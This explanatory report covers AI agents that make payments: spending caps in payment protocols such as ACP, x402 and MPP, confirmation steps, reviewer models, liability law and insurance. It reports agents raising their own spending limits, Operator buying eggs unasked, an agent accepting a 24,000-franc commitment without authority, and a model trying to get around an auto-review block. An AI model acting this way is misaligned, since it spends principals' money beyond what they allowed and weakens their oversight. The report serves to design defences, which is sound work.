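OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives each purchase its own payment token. In an example from the protocol's *Delegate payment*, the token allows one payment of up to $100 to a named merchant for a particular checkout. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant's payment provider issues the token, which stops working once used. This design doesn't need a running total, but it also doesn't cap total spending across purchases. It relies on the user to approve each one.

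Like Stripe, the payment company Adyen documents these limits, as does Checkout.com in *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The documentation shows that merchants can use the protocol, but not how many do.

In an x402 payment, a website replies to a request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment. Under the "exact" scheme in x402's documentation, the buyer authorises the advertised amount. Since the seller sets that amount, an agent is less likely to send its whole balance by mistake, though it can still pay a bad price or pay twice. Under "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Polygon's *Per inference billing* gives an example maximum of 50,000 base units of USDC, or five cents.

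According to Cloudflare, a service called a facilitator checks each payment and submits it to the blockchain but never holds the money. This process doesn't limit the number of requests. The x402 system already handles millions of payments a day, but its specification explicitly excludes budget management on the buyer's side, so an overall cap has to come from the agent's wallet.

**The Machine Payments Protocol.** Stripe and Tempo wrote this protocol, known as MPP, which Mao and colleagues considered the most mature of the agent-payment protocols they compared in early 2026. It was already running on Tempo's live network. MPP's *Managing agent spend* distinguishes three caps that a developer could easily confuse:

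- A maximum amount limits each charge, not the total.
- A maximum deposit limits the money reserved in one payment channel, which is an account between the agent and one seller.
- A limit on an access key, a secondary signing key for the agent, covers spending through every channel.

The developer's own software checks the first cap, the maximum deposit per channel, before it signs a payment. If that maximum is 1 dollar, an agent that opens 30 channels could still commit 30 dollars. The access key in the guide's example limits the total by allowing 10 OUSD (a stablecoin) a day, to one recipient, for seven days, so the agent could spend at most about 70 OUSD. Tempo's *Account Keychain Precompile* describes the access key's limits as part of the blockchain itself, so the network should reject a payment that exceeds them even if the agent's software is faulty.

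Channels also change how an agent should read its balance. In MPP's *Sessions*, an agent deposits 10 OUSD and pays 0.000025 OUSD for each token of text, so the deposit covers 400,000 tokens. Each voucher the agent signs is for the total used so far, so repeating one costs nothing extra. However, a program can top up a channel when it runs low, so the first deposit is not a firm limit. Any unspent deposit stays reserved until someone closes the channel or it expires, and the agent must not count that money as available.

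A card issuer can enforce a spending cap by declining charges that exceed it. Eco's *AI agent spend controls*, a vendor's guide, describes a company renewing three software subscriptions. Before the agent starts, the company creates three single-use virtual cards, each with its own merchant and maximum. The caps stay the same even if the agent misreads its balance. As of late 2026, such limits are in use in virtual card products and, alongside purchase approval, in the early rollout of ChatGPT Wallet. Visa (2026) has published a specification for card payments through MPP.

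Wallet providers offer similar controls for cryptocurrency. According to Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments*, the wallet company Crossmint provides caps per transaction and lists of approved merchants for both x402 and card payments. Coinbase's wallet offers a session cap, which protects less than a daily cap if the agent can start new sessions freely.

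These systems describe budgets differently, so a principal who uses several may have no single cap on total spending. IETF's *Delegation* (2026), a draft internet standard from September, proposes a budget format that x402, card systems and others could read. Until a shared format like this is in use, the safest overall limit is the amount in the account that funds them all.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

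A spending cap offers no protection if the agent can raise it, and researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found in 2026 that agents could raise such limits. An agent whose payment fails may treat the cap as an obstacle to finishing its task, much as the agent in Cobo's account of the Drift trade reportedly treated the approved margin. An agent that has misread its balance might also decide that the cap is out of date and raise it.

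The remedy is to let the agent spend but not set its own limits. In Tempo's source documentation from May 2026, only an account's main key can authorise, revoke or update other keys. Later documentation adds admin keys, which can also manage keys. The principal should keep the main and admin keys and give the agent only a limited key. Consensys, the company behind the MetaMask wallet, makes a similar distinction in *AI agents are handling real money*. It urged the US standards agency NIST to treat agents with unrestricted control of a key as a different risk from agents with limited permissions that the owner can revoke.

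The agent should not control the figures used to enforce the limit either. If it did, it could get around the cap by resetting the running total, supplying a lower token price, or removing an asset from the list of those the cap covers. It could also spend more by creating a second key with its own allowance, unless the cap applies to the whole account.

LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent* describes a wallet toolkit that puts its spending limits in a small piece of code that the agent's other code cannot bypass. A payment above the daily limit fails with an error. The company acknowledges that guardrails are code and can have bugs, but a small program is easier to inspect than checks scattered through a large one. A developer should still test the limit by attempting a payment just above it in every asset the wallet holds, including one the software has no price for.

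## When does human confirmation catch the error?

A confirmation step is a pause in which a person must approve a payment before the software makes it. The person may know things that no record contains, such as a price agreed by phone. But the step catches a mistake only if the agent or its software asks and the person then notices what is wrong:

share of wrong payments caught = share that reach a person × share of those that the person rejects

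If an agent asks the principal to confirm 92 of every 100 wrong payments and the principal rejects half of those, confirmation catches 46. Developers' published tests mostly measure how often an agent asks, rather than how often the principal rejects a wrong payment.

### What the step has to do

For confirmation to catch an error, the payment must wait until the person answers. In some agents, the rule about asking is only part of the model's instructions, so the model decides whether to ask. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was one of these. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes its instruction to ask before submitting a purchase but not before adding items to a cart. As with balance checks, building the pause into the payment software is safer.

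The software must treat no reply as a refusal, because a confirmation request that lets the payment go ahead unanswered protects only a user who is watching. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, this OpenAI agent needs the user's input to check out a shopping cart, but can carry on without a reply in some other situations. If the user replies an hour later, the software should read the balance and price again, and ask again if either has changed much.

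The confirmation screen should show facts taken from the account and the pending transaction. It can also show the agent's reason for paying, labelled as the agent's own statement. The software must then send exactly what the person approved.

### Two requests for the Lobstar Wilde transfer

Suppose the agent had needed Pash's approval and had written the request itself: "Send treasure David the tokens I just bought?" Pash had seen the agent make such gifts and, as pashpashpash writes, found the habit amusing. He would have had no reason to refuse, because the agent would have stated its mistake as fact in the request.

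Software could have built a different request from the same pending transfer:

| Field | What Pash would have seen |
|---|---|
| Asset and amount | 52,439,283 LOBSTAR |
| Current value | About $250,000 |
| Share of holdings | 100% of the wallet's LOBSTAR |
| Recipient | The full address, which this wallet has never paid before |
| Agent's stated reason | A gift of 4 SOL, about $320 |

The value is the lowest published valuation, and the share assumes that the agent sent everything it held. The two dollar figures are the most useful. The number of tokens alone might not have alarmed Pash, since 52 million units of a very cheap token could be worth very little. The 100% is also ambiguous, because a correct gift would show the same figure if the wallet had been empty before the purchase.

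OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the product, includes an example of a good confirmation request in which the agent tells a user that it has selected all the emails under one label and asks whether to delete them. The request doesn't give the number of emails. A user who expected 20 could approve the deletion of 2,000, although the card shows a screenshot next to the request that might have revealed the difference.

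A confirmation request should show more than the recipient's address. Operator often made mistakes when it copied Bitcoin wallet addresses by reading them off the screen, and a person comparing two long strings of random characters could easily miss an error. A saved name and the date of the last payment are easier to check. If the payment may be a duplicate, the request should also show that the agent tried to send the same amount four minutes ago and doesn't know the outcome, because "20 USDC to the designer" looks just as correct the second time.

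### How reliably agents ask

The most recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management software. It designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask.

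| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | Unauthorised transactions with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Users get the policy by default, so the last column is closer to what they would experience. The policy cut Sol's rate by about four-fifths and Astra's by just over a third. With the policy, Astra did only slightly better than Terra, and the difference may be due to chance, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests. Rates in ordinary use should be much lower, since OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes. Even so, a written policy did not reliably prevent unauthorised transactions.

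Models score higher on an easier test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for confirming financial transactions and 0.94 for confirmations in general. GPT-5.2 had already scored 1.00 for transactions, so this test can no longer show improvement there. If the 1.00 is rounded, up to five payments in 1,000 could still have gone unconfirmed. Developers who build on the model can also set their own confirmation policy, so an agent in another company's product may ask for confirmation less often.

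What a user has permitted can also become unclear during a long job. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously. When OpenAI changed a dot's task or permissions partway through, the dot responded correctly in 45 of 49 tests, including all 17 with an explicit permission change. But in a test with a series of related tasks, where users often didn't spell out changes in what they allowed, moderate breaches rose from 8.6% of runs to 19.7% when the number of intervening tasks increased from five to ten. OpenAI's examples of such breaches include edits to shared documents but no payments. Still, these results are a good reason to make each approval valid for only one payment.

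The older figures are similar. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that required it, and in 100.0% of those that involved completing a financial transaction. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test, and doesn't say how many cases it tested for either figure. The agent was also supposed to refuse some tasks, such as transfers between financial accounts, even if the user approved them. It refused such high-stakes financial tasks only 89.0% of the time.

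The Operator card includes more detail. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious:

- an email to the wrong person
- two cases of labels removed from large numbers of emails
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food order

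OpenAI then tested whether the model asked for confirmation when it should, using 607 tasks in 20 categories. It did so 92% of the time on average, which implies roughly 49 missed requests if the categories were of similar size.

OpenAI's system card says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users would have to reject about 98% of the mistakes they see (0.90 ÷ 0.92) to reach that figure. The card describes no test of whether users noticed the mistakes, so the 90% is better read as an estimate for very attentive users.

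### The eggs that nobody approved

A few weeks after Operator's release, it bought groceries without asking. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, had asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to his grocery services so that it could search, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Then he walked away from his computer. Minutes later, an alert from his card app told him that he had just bought something on Instacart, a delivery service. NZ Herald reprinted his column, which lists the charges:

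| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A dozen eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

The total matches the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

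A confirmation request might not have shown Fowler the right price either. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees. If Operator had put that figure in a request, he would have approved a purchase that cost $11.75 more. In another test, it offered him an internet plan for $13 a month, but the page listed −$13, meaning $13 less than the $68 he was already paying. When Fowler asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the correct figure.

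OpenAI had another safeguard, "watch mode", which paused Operator on sensitive sites such as email services when the user became inactive or left the page. If it had been active on Instacart, it would probably have stopped the purchase after Fowler walked away. But it requires the user to keep watching, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve one correct request after another may stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. That figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To tell whether users have stopped reading, a developer needs to know how many bad requests they approve, and could find out by inserting deliberately wrong payments in a test account.

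Research on browser warnings suggests that people pay attention to some interruptions. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, which may explain part of the difference. In a brain-scanning study by Anderson and colleagues (2015), the brain's response to a warning dropped sharply the second time people saw it, but dropped less if the warning's appearance changed.

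Payment requests have the same problem as certificate warnings, because nearly all of them are correct. If an agent makes 20 payments a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, a principal who approves everything will approve a mistake about once every 50 days. Frequent requests also take up time the agent is supposed to save. When Operator came out, Sherwood News expected supervising it would probably take longer than doing the task yourself, and the newsletter thezvi noted that it often asked for confirmation several times.

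### Three approvers and one misleading screen

Adding approvers doesn't help much if they all rely on the same wrong information. One example, which involved no AI agent, is a payment Citibank made in August 2020. The bank administered a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders. Three people approved the payment, which mistakenly sent the lenders almost $900 million of the bank's own money.

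Federal judge Jesse Furman described what happened in a 2021 ruling. The bank's software could make the interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal (here, the sum originally lent) inside the bank, staff had to fill in three fields to redirect it to an internal account, but they filled in only one. A contractor entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three believed that one field was enough.

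The software warned that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The approvers expected the interest to leave, so the warning matched what they believed. A warning that included the amount, such as "$900 million will leave the bank", would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

If three approvers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share a mistaken belief and see the same screen, with nothing on it to contradict that belief, they can all miss the same error, and the second and third approvals add very little. A company with several approvers could ask one of them to calculate the amount from the invoice before seeing the agent's figure.

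### Which payments should a person approve?

There are alternatives to asking a person to confirm every payment. The time estimates below use the earlier example of an agent that pays 100 bills a month, only one of them above $200. They assume that two of the smaller bills are from new suppliers and that a person spends 30 seconds on each request.

| Choice | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Time it costs |
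|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Any error visible on the screen | Errors that a tired approver waves through | 50 minutes a month, plus delays while payments wait |
| Approve payments above $200 or to a new recipient | Large overpayments and payments to strangers | Small errors and duplicates to known recipients | 90 seconds a month, plus delays for three payments |
| Delay every payment by an hour, with a right to cancel | Any error somebody notices within the hour | Everything, if nobody reads the alerts | No approval time, but every payment is an hour late |
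| Review by a second model | Payments that conflict with the instructions or records it sees | Errors that it shares with the first model | Usually seconds per payment, plus a person's time for any it flags |

Requiring human approval above a threshold suits accounts where most payments are small. As with a cap, the software has to calculate the value of each payment itself and add up payments to the same recipient. For Lobstar Wilde, a $500 threshold would have worked like a $500 cap, except that Pash could still have approved a larger gift. Requiring approval for new recipients would have interrupted almost every gift. A $200 threshold would not have caught the egg purchase, and a new-recipient rule would also have missed it if Instacart had already been approved.

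A delay works well when the principal gets an immediate alert. Fowler saw the charge within minutes, so he could have cancelled the eggs if the payment had still been on hold. For a blockchain transfer, the delay must come before the software submits the transaction. A delay doesn't suit purchases that can't wait.

A second model can compare a purchase with the original request, and might have noticed that a request to "find the cheapest" eggs was not an instruction to buy them. OpenAI uses such a reviewer, auto-review, in its Codex software. To test it for dots, OpenAI altered records of real employee sessions so that an action was no longer allowed. It used 30 cases for each type of problem, including spending money without sufficient approval. The reviewer generally did well, but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. Even a perfect score on 30 cases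 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

These tests were about permission, not misread balances. A reviewer that sees only the first agent's statement that it has just bought 52 million tokens may accept it, much as each of Citibank's approvers accepted what the others believed. The reviewer also needs to see the purchase receipt and the earlier balance, and the payment software has to enforce its decision. When auto-review blocked an action in another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar action, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it.

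## Who bears the loss, and can the money be recovered?

The principal bears the loss from a mistaken payment unless the recipient returns the money or a law or contract makes somebody else pay. Suppose a US customer owes a carpenter $500 and her agent sends $5,000, with no attacker involved. Her chance of recovering the extra $4,500 depends first on how the agent paid.

### One mistake, three kinds of payment

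| | Credit card | Bank transfer | Blockchain transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The carpenter, before the charge settles | Her bank, before it sends the money | Usually nobody, once the software has submitted it |
| Who can reverse it later | The carpenter or the card issuer | The carpenter, or sometimes the banks | The recipient |
| Time limit | A written dispute within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge | Five banking days for a routine US transfer, and no right of reversal for an instant one | None, because no reversal procedure exists |
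| What she must show | The $500 bill, and that she received nothing for the rest | That the amount was wrong | Whatever persuades the recipient or a court |

A credit card gives her the most protection. If the carpenter refuses a refund, she can dispute the charge under Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit. The issuer must normally settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. Her best argument is that the carpenter delivered nothing for the extra $4,500. That argument would fail if the agent had ordered ten chairs instead of one and the carpenter had delivered all ten.

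The rules for recovering a bank transfer depend on the network. ACH, which carries most routine US transfers, allows a reversal if the payment was a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient or was for the wrong amount. The reversal can still fail if the recipient has emptied the account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs wires, allows cancellation for similar reasons after the recipient's bank has accepted the wire, but only if that bank agrees or the network's rules allow it. With an instant payment, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back.

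### Authorised, but wrong

Consumer law protects people mainly against payments they did not authorise. In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer started without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit (DLA Piper, 2025). If the carpenter's payment met that definition, the bank would have to refund most or all of it, provided she reported it in time.

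According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a consumer authorised a transfer if she gave an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent then did something she didn't intend. She could argue that an agent told to pay $500 had no authority to send $5,000, but she would be arguing against that presumption. Under the regulation, the presumption lasts until she tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, so revoking access protects her only against later mistakes.

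She would be better off if a criminal had been involved. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says in its guidance *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that transfers made with stolen or fraudulently obtained credentials count as unauthorised.

Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) notes that Regulation E also lists an "incorrect" transfer as an error that a bank must correct. If an agent mistakenly tells a bank to send $5,000 and the bank does so, the bank will probably say that it made no error, although the word "incorrect" might seem to cover the agent's mistake.

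Goodwin explains that a credit card payment is authorised if the person who started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct gave the other party good reason to believe that the agent could act for her. A saved card and a working login may be enough to create apparent authority.

It is also hard to prove what the shopper told the agent. A bank may see what the agent spent but not what she authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference. A signed record of her limits, such as a mandate in Google's AP2 protocol, would help prove this, but it doesn't decide who pays, a criticism Luitel (2026) makes of the protocol in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*.

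Wires fall outside Regulation E, although New York's attorney general has challenged this in court for wires that consumers order online. According to Orrick's *Managing Fraud Risk in Consumer Wires* (2025), a federal judge let the case proceed in January 2025. The case concerns unauthorised payment orders, so even a complete win for the state might not help someone whose own agent sent the wrong amount.

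In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. A customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If the bank disputes the claim, it has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record of a correct login isn't necessarily enough. The EU's second Payment Services Directive has much the same rules.

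British law still doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. In *Banks want AI to manage your money*, Dunham, a consumer lawyer, imagines a customer who tells an agent to move £5,000 into savings and finds that it has moved £50,000. He thinks the answer could depend on the permissions she gave, how the bank authenticated the payment and what went wrong. In his view, she wouldn't automatically get a refund, and the bank wouldn't automatically avoid liability.

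### Banks rewrite their terms

In October and November 2026, several large US banks tried to settle by contract who bears the loss. The table in National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* shows two approaches. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab do not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Wells Fargo allows it at the customer's risk, and from 24 November its terms treat all transactions started by an agent as authorised. Chase's new agreement will also treat them as authorised from January 2027.

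TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's updated terms hold customers responsible for what third-party agents do, and that Citizens and PNC have made similar changes. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who should be liable, and that the bank believes a person should approve money leaving an account.

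These terms do not automatically override federal law, as Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out. Customers cannot sign away the protections of the statute behind Regulation E. But if Goodwin's reading is right, the law already treats many of these payments as authorised, so customers have little protection to begin with. Hill's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (2026) reports that financial services lawyers expect litigation over this.

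If a bank insists that the agent's instruction was the customer's own, that position could help her. She can reply that the wrong amount was therefore her own mistake, and the reversal rules for ACH and wires cover such mistakes.

### Contracts made by software

An agent can also commit its principal to a purchase before any money moves. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*, a Romanian news report, retells the case of an entrepreneur who asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at Davos. While he slept, the agent accepted a commitment of 24,000 Swiss francs without his authority.

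Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under Section 14, software can form a contract for the people using it even if none of them knew about or reviewed what it did, so the lack of human review doesn't cancel an order.

Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Someone who orders 10 chairs instead of 1 through a shop's automated system can cancel the order if the system gave her no chance to correct the error. She must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule covers an error by an individual dealing with someone else's software, but it does not clearly cover an error by her own software, such as an LLM agent. A shop that displays a confirmation page can also argue that it gave the agent a chance to correct the order.

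Outside that rule, the general law of mistake applies. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sets out the US test for a mistake by one side. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and seriously harm the person who made it, and that person must not have taken on the risk of it. In addition, either the other side knew or should have known of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

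In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge counts when both sides of a trade use software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault left the exchange with almost no orders, and its software began closing some customers' positions automatically. B2C2, a trading firm, sold ether to those customers at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2's software used 10 as a fallback price when it lacked market data. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

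Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known. The majority held that because this software only did what its programmer had told it to do, the court should look at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. When he set the fallback price, he did not believe that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so the contracts stood and Quoine was in breach. One judge dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

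A principal whose agent overpays an automated seller would find the majority's test hard to meet, because she would have to show that the seller's programmer expected mistakes of this kind and meant to profit from them. The test may also fit LLM agents badly. The court relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, but a developer can't foresee each output of a language model. The ruling binds only Singapore's courts, although courts elsewhere may find it persuasive.

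### Getting the money back from the recipient

If the bank won't refund the customer, she can still claim against the carpenter. Under the law of restitution, someone who receives money by mistake must generally return it, even if he did nothing wrong. She would have to show that she paid $5,000, that she owed $500 and that the payment was a mistake. The carpenter could defend himself by showing that he honestly relied on the money and spent it in a way he can't undo, or that she owed him the rest for another job.

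Claims like this can take a long time even when the recipient is known. Citibank knew which Revlon lenders it had paid by mistake, but some of them kept about $500 million until the bank won an appeal in 2022. For $5,000, a small claims court may be enough, but the claimant still needs the defendant's name and address.

A blockchain address doesn't identify the recipient. The principal can follow the tokens on the public ledger, and if they reach an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court may order the exchange to name the account holder. The legal work can easily cost more than $5,000. The recipient may also live abroad, or may have spent the money before the principal finds them.

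In the Lobstar Wilde transfer, the recipient could say that he asked for a gift from an agent known for giving tokens away, and got one. Pash would have to prove a mistake that happened inside the agent, and his own account is the only evidence of it. Even if Pash won, the two sides could argue over whether the recipient owed the quoted value of the tokens or the roughly $40,000 he got for them.

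### What regulators and advisers said in 2026

Regulators have so far issued warnings but no rules on who pays. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told firms to watch for agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). This warning gives customers no new right to a refund. According to National Law Review, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and said that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

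Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* explains that the insurance behind brokerage accounts replaces missing assets when a broker fails, but does not cover a trade the customer didn't intend. Finder read the disclosures of five trading platforms, and all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. But Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, which could help the customer prove an error.

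Card networks have concentrated on preventing mistakes. Visa is building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* names American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. The article also recommends a separate account with a limited balance and real-time alerts. After an error, the customer should contact the bank, dispute the payment in writing, revoke the agent's access, and save screenshots of the transactions and the session transcript as evidence.

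### Insuring the agent's mistakes

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose instead that someone agree to cover the loss before the agent starts. Their Agentic Risk Standard borrows three arrangements from finance. With escrow, a third party holds the agent provider's fee until the work passes a check. With collateral, the provider deposits money that it loses if the agent fails in a way the agreement covers. With underwriting, an insurer charges the user a premium and promises to pay for a covered loss.

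Escrow is enough for a job such as writing a report, because the user can inspect the result before the fee is released. It isn't enough when the agent has to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result. The paper's example is a user called Andy, who wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars:

1. Andy and the provider sign an agreement that states the task, the deadline and a $2 fee, which goes into escrow.
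2. The underwriter asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for $1 of collateral.
3. If both pay, the agent receives the $10. If the provider refuses, Andy can cancel or continue at his own risk.
4. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange was correct, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back.
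6. If the agent failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit.

The standard makes the provider and the underwriter bear the loss from a mistaken payment, but it does not recover the money. This only works if the provider is separate from the user. Pash ran Lobstar Wilde himself, so any collateral would have been his own money.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, which failed 15% of the time on average. The underwriter's premium was:

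premium = estimated chance of failure × (money at risk − collateral) × (1 + markup)

With no markup and perfect risk estimates, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a 10% markup, it ended with $3,419. When the markup reached 100%, users bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. The collateral requirements also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

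These loss figures exclude the premiums users paid, so the percentages overstate how much users gained. The $1,412 debt is weak evidence that a markup is necessary. Under the model's rules, a premium with no markup breaks even on average, so the debt probably reflects chance in a single run. A real underwriter would still need a markup to cover its costs and survive a bad year.

Mistakes in estimating the risk did far more damage. When the underwriter recognised none of the risk, the formula set the premium at zero. Users took out insurance for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. The simulation let it keep paying claims with money it didn't have, but a real insurer would have gone bankrupt and left users unpaid.

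Hua and colleagues describe the simulation as deliberately minimal and not calibrated to real failure rates. Some of them have a commercial interest in the standard. Two of the seven work for t54.ai, the start-up that publishes the standard's code, and one works for Virtuals ACP, whose payment system already uses a similar escrow. The others are at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia and Stanford.

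They identify pricing the risk as the main obstacle to insuring these payments. For a $5,000 payment with no collateral, the premium before any markup is $5 if the agent loses the money once in 1,000 payments, $50 if it does so once in 100, and $750 at the simulation's average rate. No published test shows which rate is closest to that of ordinary payments. The simulation also treats failures as independent, but a faulty software update could affect thousands of agents on the same day, and the underwriter would face all of their claims at once.
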